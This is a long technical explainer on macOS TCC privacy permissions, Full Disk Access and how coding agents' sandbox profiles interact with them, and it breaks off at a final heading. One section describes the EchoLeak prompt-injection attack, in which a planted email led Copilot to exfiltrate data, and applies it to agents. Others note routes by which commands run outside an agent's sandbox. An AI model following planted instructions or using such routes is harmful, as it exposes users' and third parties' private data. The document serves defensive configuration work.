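A program can get a file's size, owner and dates without opening it by using the system call `stat`, which fails if the file doesn't exist. Tsai's archive, *Posts Tagged “Transparency Consent and Control (TCC)”*, lists a December 2020 post titled "Sandbox Doesn't Protect Files From stat()".

The title is weak evidence about current versions of macOS, but the gap it describes would fit the sandbox's design, which treats reading metadata and reading contents as separate operations, so a rule can allow one and hold up the other. If the gap exists, an agent that found a private document's path in a log or configuration file might be able to confirm that the document exists and see when it last changed. Users can test their own version by running `stat` on a known file in Documents from a terminal that has no access to the folder.

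### When the kernel log reports a refusal

The kernel log describes refusals in terms of "System Policy", and this can mislead people about the cause. In *Kernel Sandbox/System Policy intermittently denies ALL file access (not just mount syscall)*, a user of macOS 26.5.2 describes two network shares that kept failing with "Operation not permitted", 30 to 80 times a day or more. The log contained lines of this form:

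`System Policy: ls(28547) deny(1) file-read-data`

The affected programs included `ls`, `perl` and Python, none of which had its own sandbox. Full Disk Access was already on, and the user concluded that the kernel's policy, not TCC, was blocking access.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the log line, because the kernel also enforces TCC's refusals. A developer on Apple's forums saw the same kind of message for an app without a sandbox. A reply suggested that a code signing problem was interfering with TCC, and the developer, whose app was unsigned, thought this was probably right. To tell the cases apart, a user would need to look for `tccd` entries from the same moment, like those in Oakley's extracts.

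In the user's later tests, a file on the Mac's own disk stayed readable throughout seven bursts of refusals. One network share failed all seven times and the other failed four times. This would fit a fault in how macOS applies its rule for network volumes, whether or not TCC is involved. Whatever the cause, Full Disk Access was not enough to make every read succeed.

### A sandbox for programs that have none

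The macOS kernel sandbox checks file requests against the platform policy even for command-line tools and coding agents often described as "unsandboxed", which have neither the App Sandbox nor a Seatbelt profile. TCC relies on those checks to detect when a program requests a protected file. The name `sandboxd` in a log therefore does not mean that an agent has applied a profile to itself.

Turning off an agent's own sandbox therefore does not turn off TCC. The limits in the agent's profile no longer apply, but its commands still pass through the platform policy, and `tccd` still allows or denies access based on the terminal's permissions.

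## What an agent can read when its terminal has Full Disk Access

A coding agent started in a terminal that has Full Disk Access can normally read the user's messages, mail and documents without a prompt. This conclusion rests on three premises:

1. When a command asks for protected data, TCC checks the permissions of the responsible process.
2. For a command run in a terminal, the responsible process is the terminal app.
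3. The terminal app has Full Disk Access.

If all three are true, the agent and every command it runs can read nearly all the data that TCC protects. TCC does not prompt for this access because the user has already granted the terminal Full Disk Access.

### Where each premise can fail

The first premise leaves out some cases. TCC may base its decision on an app partway along the attribution chain, as Mozilla found with Firefox. And if the user has picked a folder in an Open dialog, the kernel can let the app read it without consulting TCC.

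Whether the second premise holds depends on how the user started the agent. It fails if the terminal disclaims its child processes, or if the agent runs in an editor, over SSH or under `launchd`. It also fails for the Claude agent built into Xcode 26.3. In *Xcode 26.3 Claude Agent can't access Desktop folder*, a user found that TCC had stored decisions about access to the Desktop and Downloads folders under the path of the agent's own program file.

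A terminal doesn't have Full Disk Access unless someone turns it on. An app can appear in the Full Disk Access list in System Settings without having that access. In macOS 26.4, Oakley's test app was listed although he had not given it permission, according to The Eclectic Light Company. Only the switch beside the app's name shows whether the user has allowed access. Turning the switch off has no effect on an app until the user quits and reopens it, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders*, which covers macOS 15.

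Even when all three premises are true, something other than TCC may block a read. Unix permissions still apply, as do any read restrictions in the agent's own Seatbelt profile. In *Detecting Full Disk Access on macOS 27*, the Apple engineer Kevin Elliott warns that Endpoint Security, the interface that security products use to monitor and block activity, can make a read fail despite Full Disk Access.

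Some failures have no clear cause. A user of macOS 26.4.1 reported in the thread *macOS Tahoe 26.4* that Terminal and iTerm2 could not list a project folder inside Documents after Claude Code had worked there, although both had Full Disk Access. The user blamed an attribute that macOS had attached to the folder, but nobody there confirmed this. Another participant had seen several reports of apps that seemed to have Full Disk Access but behaved as if they didn't.

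Most of these exceptions give the agent less access than the argument implies, but users can't rely on any of them. Someone deciding whether to run an agent in a terminal with Full Disk Access should assume the agent can read everything the permission covers.

### What Full Disk Access covers

Apple's *App privacy access settings* describes Full Disk Access as access to all files on the Mac, including data from Mail, Messages, Safari and Home (the app for controlling household devices), as well as Time Machine backups and certain administrative settings for all users.

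The table compares a terminal without Full Disk Access, and with no earlier decisions stored, to one that has it.

| Data | Without Full Disk Access | With Full Disk Access |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, Mail and Safari data | No access | Readable in macOS 26 and 27 |
| Time Machine backups | No access | Readable in macOS 26 and 27 |
| Desktop, Documents, Downloads | Prompt for each folder | Readable in macOS 26 and 27 |
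| Private data of other developers' sandboxed apps | Prompt in macOS 26, no access in macOS 27 | Readable in macOS 26, probably also in macOS 27 |
| SSH keys, cloud credentials, most dotfiles | Readable | Readable |

The evidence is strongest for Messages. In August 2026, shortly before the release of macOS 27, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Messages plugin for ChatGPT needs Full Disk Access during setup. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026), published in October, explains that Meta's Muse agent, then at the centre of a dispute over a journalist's messages, also needs Full Disk Access because macOS protects the Messages database. Heer also quotes a statement in which Apple lists files, mail, messages and browsing history among the data that apps with this permission can expose.

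Oakley found that in macOS 26.4 an app could not get access to Time Machine backups through an ordinary consent prompt. These backups can contain files the user has since deleted and old versions of documents.

Full Disk Access probably lets an agent read other apps' data on macOS 27, but this is the least certain entry. Apple's release note on the change to other developers' containers does not mention Full Disk Access, and *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* predicts that backup tools will miss these containers. But the paper also reports that Apple has suggested temporary Full Disk Access as a stopgap for processes without a bundle identifier, which would make little sense if the permission didn't help. Apple's description of Full Disk Access still includes data from other apps.

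Whether macOS protects browser data depends on the browser and the macOS version. Before macOS 27, other browsers' profiles, the folders where they keep history and settings, did not have the same protection as Safari's data. Mozilla's *Bug 1932976* proposed moving Firefox profiles into a container so that other apps would need the user's approval to read them. macOS 27 protects some of these folders without moving them, and BrowserFairy's page *macOS 27* says its link-opening app needs permission to read Chrome, Firefox, Brave and Edge profiles.

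Full Disk Access does not decrypt anything. An agent may be able to copy the file where the macOS keychain stores passwords, but its contents are encrypted and the keychain has its own access rules.

### Secrets that TCC does not protect

TCC does not protect some of a developer's most valuable files. These include SSH keys, which let their owner log in to servers or upload code, and cloud credentials, which let command-line tools rent computers or read or delete company databases. Developers usually keep both in hidden folders such as `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`. Other dotfiles (files and folders whose names begin with a dot) hold command histories, access tokens and the settings of many tools.

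A terminal needs no privacy permission to read folders such as `.ssh` and `.aws`. In the macOS 26.4 tests, Oakley found no sign of protection for standard folders in the home folder other than Desktop, Documents and Downloads. He did not list `.ssh` or `.aws` among the folders he tested, but cloud companies' command-line tools read their credentials every time they run, even in terminals with no privacy permissions, which suggests that these folders are unprotected too.

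The additions in macOS 27 concern app data, and even there they are selective. A post quoted in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, on Tsai's blog, describes finding that Terminal could no longer open Firefox's profile folder but could still open the neighbouring folder of MacPass, a password manager. ("Golden Gate" is Apple's name for macOS 27.)

A file's protection depends more on its location than its content. A dotfile inside Documents has that folder's protection, while a tax return in a new folder at the top level of the home folder has none. Apple similarly warns that if a user moves the photo library out of its usual place, macOS no longer protects it from other apps.

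Turning off Full Disk Access stops an agent from reading the user's messages and mail, but not their SSH keys. Protecting the keys requires another measure, such as a Seatbelt rule that denies reads of `~/.ssh`.

### Finding notes about a lease

Suppose a user of macOS 26 asks a coding agent with no Seatbelt profile to "find my notes about the lease". Some of the notes are in a text file in Documents and others are in Apple's Notes app. The user has also discussed the lease with the landlord by email and in Messages.

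First, the user runs the agent in a terminal without Full Disk Access. The agent searches the project folder, finds nothing and moves on to the home folder. When the search reaches Documents, TCC checks whether the terminal has Full Disk Access, then whether the user has already allowed or denied it access to Documents. It finds neither, so it shows a prompt that names the terminal, and the search pauses until the user answers.

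If the user agrees, the agent finds the text file. The terminal can now read everything in Documents and keeps this permission for later sessions. If the user refuses, the search fails with "Operation not permitted", and later attempts fail without another prompt. The user decides separately about Desktop and Downloads.

The agent cannot read the mail or messages. It probably cannot read the Notes app's data either, because copying data from the app's container fails even with `sudo`, according to Mysk's *CVE-2026-28910* (2026). A well-behaved agent would tell the user which places it couldn't search, so the user could paste in the missing note.

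If the user makes the same request in a terminal with Full Disk Access, TCC's first check succeeds every time, so no prompt appears. The agent finds the text file, and it can also open the Notes database and search the emails and messages. Its answer is likely to be better, since "my notes" could mean any of these. Better answers are the main reason someone might want an agent to have this much access.

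But the word "lease" may also appear in an email to a lawyer about ending the tenancy early, or in a message to a friend about money. The agent has to read a passage to judge whether it is relevant. Whatever a search command prints normally becomes part of the model's input, and if the model runs on a company's servers, that text leaves the Mac. The landlord and the friend have no say in this. Fortune reported that the privacy company Proton similarly said ChatGPT's Messages plugin can affect people who never use ChatGPT.

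macOS 27 adds a complication for the terminal without Full Disk Access. If the notes are in another company's notes app, macOS denies access without a prompt, and a program can easily mistake the error for a missing file. The agent might then report that the user has no notes about the lease.

### Mistakes and prompt injection

An agent can expose private data even when no attacker is involved. For example, it might save the results of a broad search in the project folder, then include that file when it uploads the project's code. With Full Disk Access, the results could contain messages and mail as well as source code.

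Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, hoping the model will follow them. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An attacker could plant instructions in a single email, and Copilot would carry them out later, when the recipient asked about something unrelated. The stolen data would leave through an image that the software loaded automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have used it.

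A coding agent with Full Disk Access is exposed to the same kind of attack as EchoLeak, though EchoLeak did not involve a Mac or a terminal. Anyone can send the user an email, so a stranger can put hostile instructions where the agent may find them during a search. The mailbox also contains data worth stealing, and coding agents can usually send data out because they upload code and download packages for their work.

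TCC offers no defence once the agent follows an attacker's instructions. If the agent runs `cat` on the Messages database, TCC checks the same permission for the same responsible process, whether the user or an attacker prompted the command.

Withholding Full Disk Access limits the damage that instructions hidden in a downloaded project can do, but they could still lead an agent to SSH keys or cloud credentials.

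### Changing the privacy settings themselves

Before macOS 27, an app with Full Disk Access could gain permissions that Full Disk Access does not include. The user's TCC database was an ordinary file in the home folder, so the app could change the user's recorded decisions there without a prompt.

A program could not grant Full Disk Access by editing the user's database, because macOS records that permission only in the system-wide one, according to Huntress' *Full Transparency*. But the user's database held other valuable permissions. In *User TCC DB inaccessible for CI setups*, a developer describes editing user databases on test machines so that automated tests could, among other things, control other apps without waiting for prompts. An agent under an attacker's influence could have edited the database in the same way to operate apps as well as read files.

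macOS 27 moved the user's database to a protected system container. The developer found that direct changes now seemed impossible, while the system-wide database worked as before. A post quoted in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* welcomed the move because attackers with Full Disk Access can no longer modify a user's privacy settings. A commenter there added that both databases are still writable on a Mac with SIP turned off, so the new protection depends on SIP.

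The change also broke a common test for Full Disk Access, in which an app tries to read the old database file. *Detecting Full Disk Access on macOS 27*, by a developer of backup software, reports that this read now fails even when the app has the permission. Elliott suggested that the app instead try to read a sample of the files it needs. On macOS 27, an agent that relies on the old test could wrongly tell a user that the terminal lacks Full Disk Access.

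### Why developers turn it on

If the terminal lacks Full Disk Access, a command may fail with "Operation not permitted" when it tries to read a file that the user owns and can open in the Finder. The message does not mention privacy settings, so the failure can be hard to understand.

The Eclectic Light Company recommended Full Disk Access in *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* for users who want command-line tools to reach protected folders. In a later explainer, from November 2025, it said that when an app has trouble with protected folders, it is usually simplest to add the app to the Full Disk Access list first. It also warned that this can leave many apps with access they don't need, and advised users to review the list periodically.

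Backup scripts are a stronger reason to grant the terminal Full Disk Access. A script that copies the home folder has to read everything in it, and one that runs at night can't wait for someone to answer a prompt. If it skips the folders it can't read, the user may not notice until they try to restore a file. Tools that measure disk use have a milder form of this problem. One developer found that an app's total for a folder was lower than the Finder's because the app couldn't read some subfolders.

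Other people just want fewer interruptions. Heer gave the permission to Terminal, among other apps, to avoid requests while moving around his drives.

### The 2022 debate about Terminal

In September 2022, when macOS 12 was current, the Mac developer Jeff Johnson argued that people who gave Terminal Full Disk Access were giving away more than they realised. Tsai quoted the argument in *Terminal and Full Disk Access* (2022), and several developers debated it in the comments.

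Johnson observed that any app without the App Sandbox could have Terminal run a script, which would then run with Terminal's permissions instead of the app's. Giving Terminal Full Disk Access in effect gave it to every unsandboxed app on the Mac. If Terminal still behaves this way, an agent that runs as a desktop app could reach the same data without being started from a terminal.

John Daniel, another developer, called the concern ridiculous. He replied that terminals are tools for developers and experts, and that Terminal does not have Full Disk Access by default, so users must turn it on deliberately. He thought ordinary users almost always did so because someone on social media had told them to.

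Johnson answered that nobody disputed the default. He wanted to explain the consequences to people who might not know them, and he intended to leave Full Disk Access on for his own Terminal. Tsai disagreed with Daniel about who uses the setting. In Tsai's experience, non-experts sometimes need it to troubleshoot a Mac when TCC isn't working properly. Unlike `sudo`, the permission does not expire, so he guessed that many people leave it on afterwards.

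Daniel's reply is accurate about the default, and it is somewhat persuasive when an expert chooses each command. It is much less persuasive for a coding agent, because the user may have turned on Full Disk Access for a backup script, while the agent's commands come from a model and may run before the user reads them. Tsai's point also applies, since coding agents let people with little command-line experience work in a terminal.

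One commenter suggested giving Full Disk Access to iTerm but not to Terminal. This might stop other apps from getting that access through Terminal, but an agent started in iTerm would still have it.

Oakley advises against leaving Terminal with Full Disk Access any longer than necessary. The Eclectic Light Company explained in April 2026 that this is partly a defence against ClickFix attacks, in which a criminal tricks someone into pasting a harmful command into Terminal. The advice suits occasional jobs such as a manual backup or repair, but it is harder to follow for a script that runs every night. A user who turns the permission off while an agent is running may also have to quit the terminal.

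## How TCC and an agent's own sandbox combine

Full Disk Access is all or nothing. Tsai gives the example of his own spam filter, SpamSieve, which needs access to the user's mail but can get it only through a permission that also covers messages and browser history. When a terminal has Full Disk Access, every coding agent that runs in it gets the same broad access.

A Seatbelt profile can narrow an agent's access without changing the terminal's permissions. But the default profiles of popular agents restrict what a command can write and leave nearly everything readable.

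### The rule of combination

A command can read a file only if TCC and the command's Seatbelt profile both allow it. The kernel checks TCC first, through the platform sandbox policy described in *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy*, and then the profile.

A command can read only the files that both TCC and the agent's sandbox profile allow, though Unix permissions and SIP may restrict it further. The profile can therefore remove some of the access granted to the terminal, but it can't add any.

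If the terminal has Full Disk Access but the sandbox profile denies reads of `~/Library/Messages`, where the Messages database is stored, the profile blocks `cat` from reading the database. If the terminal lacks Full Disk Access but the profile allows reads of the whole disk, TCC blocks `cat` instead, and no change to the profile would help.

Under this rule, giving the terminal Full Disk Access doesn't lift a denial in an agent's profile, though it does open more data to everything else that runs in the terminal. TCC comes first, so a user could in principle approve a prompt for Documents and still see the read fail because the profile denies it.

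### How the two checks differ

TCC decides by the responsible app and the kind of data. A profile's rules refer to operations and paths. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026) gives a simplified version of the profile that Codex generates for ordinary work. With a made-up project folder, it looks roughly like this:

```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow file-read*)
(allow file-write*
  (subpath "/Users/ana/code/app"))
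```

The second line blocks every operation that no other rule allows. The third allows all kinds of reading and names no path, so it covers the whole disk. The last rule allows writing inside one project folder. Nothing in the profile refers to Terminal, to the user's consent or to messages as a type of data. A rule about `~/Documents` would cover both a tax return and a desktop wallpaper in that folder, but not a copy of the tax return saved elsewhere.

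Child processes inherit the sandbox profile, so the tools Codex starts run within the same limits as Codex's own file operations, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Agent Safehouse's *Debugging Sandbox Denials*, a guide to writing such profiles for agents, recommends testing whole toolchains because a profile that suits the agent may still break something the agent runs.

TCC's link between parent and child processes is easier to break than the sandbox's. A disclaimed child process loses the terminal's permissions but keeps the sandbox profile. An app that a command starts with `open` inherits neither, although the profile's rules on Apple events may stop the command from using `open`.

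A change to Full Disk Access takes effect only when the terminal reopens, whereas Claude Code applies changes to its sandbox's file rules from the next command, according to Anthropic.

### Default rules in Claude Code

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. According to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, when Claude Code was at version 2.1.285 or later, users can turn it on with the `/sandbox` command or in a settings file. It then applies to the shell commands Claude runs and any processes those commands start.

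By default, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. It can write to the working directory, a temporary directory, and any directories the user has added. Anthropic described the read default in the same words in October 2025. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to deny, so the sandbox lets commands read passwords and keys unless they are in a denied directory. makandra's *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, from July 2026, warns that the defaults leave `~/Documents` readable.

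The rules for writing files are stricter. Even inside the working directory, a sandboxed command can't change Claude Code's own settings, shell startup files or git hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically. Otherwise, a command could put instructions in them that a program would later run outside the sandbox.

Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox. They are part of the Claude Code process, which checks its permission rules before a tool runs.

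### Default rules in Codex and deer

Codex turns on its sandbox automatically in its default permissions mode. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (May 2026), commands can write to the current workspace and temporary directories and have no network access. If the folder isn't under version control, Codex recommends a read-only mode. The workspace's `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders stay read-only.

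The sandbox allows reading across the disk, as the simplified profile shows. OpenAI's *Permissions* (July 2026), which mentions version 0.138.0, supports this indirectly. To confine reading to the workspace, its example profile starts from the built-in workspace profile and has to add a rule denying access to the root of the file system.

OpenAI's documentation says the sandbox covers both Codex's built-in file operations and the commands Codex starts. Claude Code's sandbox does not cover both. However, connectors to other apps have their own controls, as do MCP servers, which are separate programs that give an agent extra tools.

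Deer, a smaller project, runs each agent entirely inside Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, the open-source package that Claude Code's sandbox also uses (*Sandboxing*, April 2026). Each agent can write to its own copy of the developer's project, its configuration directory and `/tmp`. Until the developer adds rules, the runtime allows all reads and blocks all writes, according to Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)* (May 2026).

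| Agent | On by default | Reading | Writing | Built-in file tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, October 2026 | No | Whole disk, with some exceptions | Working directory, added directories, temporary directory | Outside the sandbox |
| Codex, May to July 2026 | Yes | Whole disk | Workspace and temporary directories, with some exceptions | Inside |
| deer, April 2026 | Yes | Whole disk, unless deer adds denials | The agent's copy of the project, its configuration, `/tmp` | Inside |

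All three depend on an interface that Apple doesn't promise to keep. Codex expects to find the command `/usr/bin/sandbox-exec`, according to the April 2026 notes for its core component, *codex-core*. A participant in the discussion *macOS Tahoe 26.4* pointed out that the command's manual page describes it as a private interface that may change without notice.

### Why the defaults allow broad reading

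Developers give mostly practical reasons for letting agents read files outside the project folder. OpenAI explains in its permissions guide that an agent has to read folders such as `/usr/bin`, which hold common tools, to get any work done. Compilers also read libraries, and package managers read settings and caches in the home folder. When Codex restricts reading, it can still allow access to a selected list of macOS system locations so that ordinary tools keep working.

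Anthropic warns that on macOS, a tool that logs in with a credential file won't work inside the sandbox if the sandbox hides that file. Each location the sandbox doesn't allow can also mean another failed command or request for approval. OpenAI presents the sandbox partly as a way to reduce "approval fatigue", in which users face so many requests that they stop reading them.

These reasons justify letting an agent read `/usr/bin` or a package cache, but not the user's messages. Codex already has a named set of locations, `:minimal`, that covers what common tools need, so a narrower default is possible. It would mean more setup for users whose tools keep files in unusual places.

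A better argument for letting commands read widely is that a command without network access can't send what it reads to anyone. Claude Code's sandbox starts with no allowed domains, and Codex turns the network off. Anthropic argues that a sandbox must limit both file and network access to be effective, and that without network limits, SSH keys, for example, could be stolen.

Private text can leave the Mac even when the sandbox blocks a command's network access, because the agent normally sends the command's output to the model's provider. A user who allows a broad domain such as `github.com` also gives a hostile script somewhere to upload data.

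### Four files and four set-ups

The table below shows what happens in macOS 26 and 27 when an agent runs `cat` on each of four files. The project is in `~/code/app`, macOS has no saved decision about the terminal's access to Documents, and the default profile is either Codex's or Claude Code's with the sandbox turned on. In the last column, the user has added denials for `~/Documents`, `~/Library/Messages` and `~/.ssh`.

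| File | No Full Disk Access, no profile | Full Disk Access, no profile | Full Disk Access, default profile | Full Disk Access, added denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project file | Readable | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| PDF in Documents | Prompt | Readable | Readable | Profile blocks it |
| Messages database | TCC blocks it | Readable | Readable | Profile blocks it |
| SSH key | Readable | Readable | Readable | Profile blocks it |

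The project file is readable in every cell. It isn't in a protected folder, so Full Disk Access makes no difference. The default profile allows reading everywhere, and none of the added denials covers `~/code`. If the project were in Documents, the first cell would be a prompt and the last would be a refusal. For that case, OpenAI's guide gives an example profile that denies `~/Documents` but allows writing in `~/Documents/codex`, which works because the more specific path takes precedence.

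In the first set-up, TCC prompts the user when the agent tries to read the PDF, and the answer also applies to later reads. In the second, Full Disk Access removes the prompt. In the third, TCC allows the read because of the terminal's grant, and the sandbox profile allows it under its broad reading rule, but the default profile stops the agent from changing or deleting the PDF. In the fourth, TCC still allows the read, but the profile blocks it.

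The Messages database differs from the PDF only in the first set-up, where TCC refuses access without a prompt because the database requires Full Disk Access. Once the terminal has that permission, the default profile leaves the conversations readable, and only the added denial protects them.

TCC doesn't protect the SSH key, so the first three cells are the same with or without Full Disk Access. The last denial makes less difference to a Claude Code user because, on macOS, commands such as `git push` already fail over SSH inside the sandbox for an unrelated reason. Anthropic recommends switching to HTTPS where possible.

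The second and third columns are identical because, for a terminal with Full Disk Access, the default profile limits writing and network use but leaves all four files readable. The second column describes a newly installed Claude Code, whose sandbox is off, and the third describes Codex.

A fifth set-up, with the default profile but no Full Disk Access, would match the first column. The profile would permit all four reads, but TCC would still prompt the user for access to the PDF and block the Messages database. A user who wants to protect both the messages and the SSH key needs to withhold Full Disk Access and also deny access to the key in the sandbox profile.

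### Fewer prompts for the same reading

Claude Code's approval prompts don't make up for the broad reading rule. Anthropic lists `cat`, `grep`, `find` and `ls` among the commands that Claude Code treats as read-only and normally runs without asking in every permission mode.

Turning on the sandbox can reduce oversight further. In its auto-allow mode, Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without approval because the operating system limits what they can do. A Python script that would have needed approval before may now run unseen. The script can no longer damage files outside the project or connect freely to the internet, but it can still read just as much of the disk. This mode therefore makes much more sense for a user worried about deleted files than for one worried about private messages.

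A user can instead choose regular permissions mode, which keeps the prompts and the sandbox together.

### Denials that miss a location

A default sandbox profile that allows all reading relies on TCC to protect personal data. TCC blocks the agent from reading the Messages database as long as the terminal lacks Full Disk Access. If the user grants the terminal that access, for example to run a backup script, the agent can read the database too. The settings in Claude Code and Codex don't change when this happens.

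Denying reads by name is an obvious remedy, but people tend to think of credentials first. *Codex CLI Filesystem Security* (2026), which dates Codex's pattern-based read denials to version 0.125 in April, opens with a list of `.env` files (which often hold passwords for a project's services), SSH keys, cloud credentials and access tokens. If only those were denied, an agent in a terminal with Full Disk Access could still read mail, messages and documents.

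makandra's developers deny the whole home folder and then allow selected paths again. This covers the PDF, the messages and the SSH key with a single rule, including any sensitive folder the user has forgotten about. It doesn't cover other disks. A Time Machine drive may hold a copy of the entire home folder, SSH keys included, and Full Disk Access lets a command read it. Anthropic has a broader setting, `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, that covers home folders and mounted volumes while keeping the working directories readable.

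Small details of configuration matter here:

- In Claude Code, a dot in an `allowRead` rule stands for the project folder if the rule is in the project's settings. In the user's own settings it stands for `~/.claude`, so the project itself would stay blocked.
- In Codex, a rule that denies `**/*.env` under the workspace roots leaves `.env` files in other projects readable.
- Codex ignores the user's default permission profile if a configuration file sets the older `sandbox_mode` option or the user passes `--sandbox`. Denials written in the new format would then have no effect.

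Sources also disagree about overlapping rules in Claude Code. The University of Vermont warned in August 2026 that `allowRead` takes precedence over `denyRead`, so users could widen access that an administrator had restricted. According to Anthropic's October documentation, the rule with the narrower path takes precedence. The behaviour may have changed between those dates, and users who depend on it should test it on a file that both rules cover.

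### Work outside the profile

A denial in Claude Code's sandbox doesn't apply to Claude's own Read tool. If the user adds `~/.ssh` to `denyRead`, `cat` can't open the SSH key, but the Read tool still can if the permission rules allow it. For Read tool access that those rules allow, every "Profile blocks it" in the worked table would become "Readable".

A Read deny rule in Claude Code's permission settings applies to the built-in tools and to file commands that Claude Code recognises, such as `cat`. On its own, it misses a Python script that opens the file itself, or a recursive `grep` that never names the file. Anthropic says Claude Code merges permission rules into the sandbox's configuration, so with the sandbox on, a single Read deny rule should cover both the built-in tools and the script, whereas `denyRead` covers only the script.

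MCP servers on the user's Mac also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. So do hooks, which in Claude Code are commands that the user sets to run at certain points in a session. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude can retry it without the sandbox's restrictions, usually after asking the user. If a rule already allows the command, such as one for `curl`, Claude can retry it without asking. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns these retries off.

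Users sometimes exempt commands from the sandbox themselves. makandra's suggested settings turn off the retries but let all `git` commands run outside the sandbox. Git can read files anywhere on the disk, and its `-c` option can make it start another program, as Anthropic notes. Claude Code may still ask before running such a command, but the kernel no longer enforces the sandbox's block on the home folder.

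Codex can also run a command outside its sandbox if the user approves, and none of the sandbox's limits then apply to that command. When its own engineers use Codex, OpenAI lets common harmless commands, such as those for viewing proposed code changes on GitHub, run outside the sandbox without approval.

TCC still applies to MCP servers and unrestricted commands that the agent starts, because they are normally still part of the terminal's attribution chain. They can't read the Messages database unless the terminal has Full Disk Access, in which case neither TCC nor the sandbox profile stops them.

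Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside the Sandbox Runtime, a container or a virtual machine to put built-in tools, MCP servers and hooks behind one boundary. deer takes this approach from the start. The Sandbox Runtime allows all reads by default, so the user still has to specify which ones to deny.

### Telling a TCC refusal from a Seatbelt refusal

When `cat` can't read a file, an agent sees "Operation not permitted" whether TCC or the agent's own sandbox profile blocked the read. Anthropic notes that a blocked network connection can produce the same error on macOS. Because the error doesn't identify the cause, an agent can easily suggest the wrong fix. The most harmful mistake is telling the user to turn on Full Disk Access when that isn't the solution.

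The quickest test is to run the same command without the profile. In Claude Code, a line typed after an exclamation mark usually runs outside the sandbox but in the same terminal. This example opens a file, reads one byte and prints nothing if it succeeds:

`! head -c 1 ~/Documents/lease.pdf > /dev/null`

If a command works directly in the terminal but fails when Claude runs it in the sandbox, the sandbox profile is the likely cause. If it fails in both places with "Operation not permitted", TCC is more likely. "Permission denied" usually points to Unix permissions instead.

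The system log gives stronger evidence. Agent Safehouse recommends watching it in a second terminal while the command runs. A short filter should catch refusals of both kinds:

`/usr/bin/log stream --predicate 'eventMessage CONTAINS "deny("'`

Log messages for refusals begin with `Sandbox:` if they come from a profile and `System Policy:` if they come from the platform sandbox policy, which includes TCC's refusals. Only an entry from `tccd` at the same moment confirms that TCC was involved. Agent Safehouse's filter for recent `sandboxd` messages should find that entry if the process name in the filter is changed to `tccd`.

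| Evidence | TCC refusal | Seatbelt refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Message from the command | "Operation not permitted" | "Operation not permitted" |
| Start of the kernel's log message | `System Policy:` | `Sandbox:` |
| Result from `tccd` | Denied, for example `authValue=0` | Allowed, or no request |
| Same command without the profile | Fails | Succeeds |
| Where to change it | Privacy & Security settings | The agent's sandbox settings |

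The log also contains many harmless refusals, because programs often try to use system services they don't need. Agent Safehouse lists several of these to filter out. A user should look for the path of the file the agent failed to access, rather than for every line containing `deny`.

Putting `codex sandbox macos --log-denials` before a command runs it in Codex's Seatbelt sandbox and lists the operations the sandbox refused. If the command fails and the file it needed isn't on the list, TCC is the more likely cause, though the tool can miss entries.

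Agent Safehouse explains how to turn each logged refusal into a rule that allows the operation. This works for refusals that begin with `Sandbox:`. For a TCC refusal, the new rule would loosen the sandbox profile, but the read would still fail.

In *macOS Tahoe 26.4*, one participant suspected that Claude Code's sandbox was blocking the user's terminals from a folder. A Seatbelt profile is unlikely to be the cause, because it confines only the process it is applied to and that process's children, and the terminals were neither.

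The quick test can also be misleading for background sessions in Claude Code. On macOS, the program that hosts these sessions requests access to Desktop, Documents and Downloads separately from the terminal, according to Anthropic. A read may therefore work in the terminal but fail in the background with "Operation not permitted", even though the sandbox profile allows it. The user has to give the host program access to the folder, and changing the sandbox settings won't help.

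## Permissions attached to files and folders

macOS stores some permissions on files and folders themselves instead of in TCC's databases, and these do not appear in System Settings. A terminal may therefore be able to read a folder that the settings show as blocked. macOS 27 also uses this method for the opposite purpose, to keep terminals and other apps out of certain folders.

### Consent and intent

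Apple explained the difference between consent and intent in a talk at its 2019 developer conference, which Tsai quotes in *Persistent File Access via com.apple.macl Xattr* (2019). With consent, macOS prompts the user when an app tries to use a file, and the answer covers a whole class of data, such as everything on the Desktop. With intent, macOS infers permission from something the user does anyway. It gives the app access before the app tries to read anything, and only to the items the user chose.

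A user can show intent by picking a document in the File Open dialog, double-clicking it, using the Open Recent command or the Finder's Open command, or dragging a file onto an app. The Eclectic Light Company explains that a separate system process displays the list of files in the File Open dialog, so the app doesn't see the rest of the folder.

The user can also choose a whole folder, which lets the app read its contents. Command-line agents have no File Open dialog, so a user would most likely show intent by dragging a file or folder into the terminal.

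### What com.apple.macl contains

macOS records intent in `com.apple.macl`, an extended attribute, which is a piece of extra data that macOS keeps with a file or folder. The last four letters stand for Mandatory Access Control List. Apple added the attribute in macOS 10.15 without announcing it.

In The Eclectic Light Company's *The MACL extended attribute* (2026), Oakley examined many of these attributes in macOS 26.4. Each record has a two-byte header and a 16-byte UUID, a mostly random identifier that stands for an app. macOS stores the records in 72-byte blocks of four and fills unused space with zeros, so an attribute of the usual size, 72 bytes, may hold one to four records.

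The header seems to determine what a record does. A record beginning `08 00` let an app list a protected folder and read the files in it. The effect of records beginning `00` is less clear. As far as Oakley knows, nobody has found a way to look up which app a UUID stands for, so the only way to identify the app is to find the same UUID in a record known to belong to it.

Oakley thinks the kernel's sandbox reads the attribute when an app asks for the file, and approves the request itself if it finds a valid record. TCC would then never receive the request, which would explain why his logs contained no entries from `tccd` in these cases. SIP protects the attribute, and if a user tries to delete it, macOS immediately puts it back. The Eclectic Light Company suggests the secrecy exists because an app that could write its own working records could get around TCC completely.

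### The Insent demonstration

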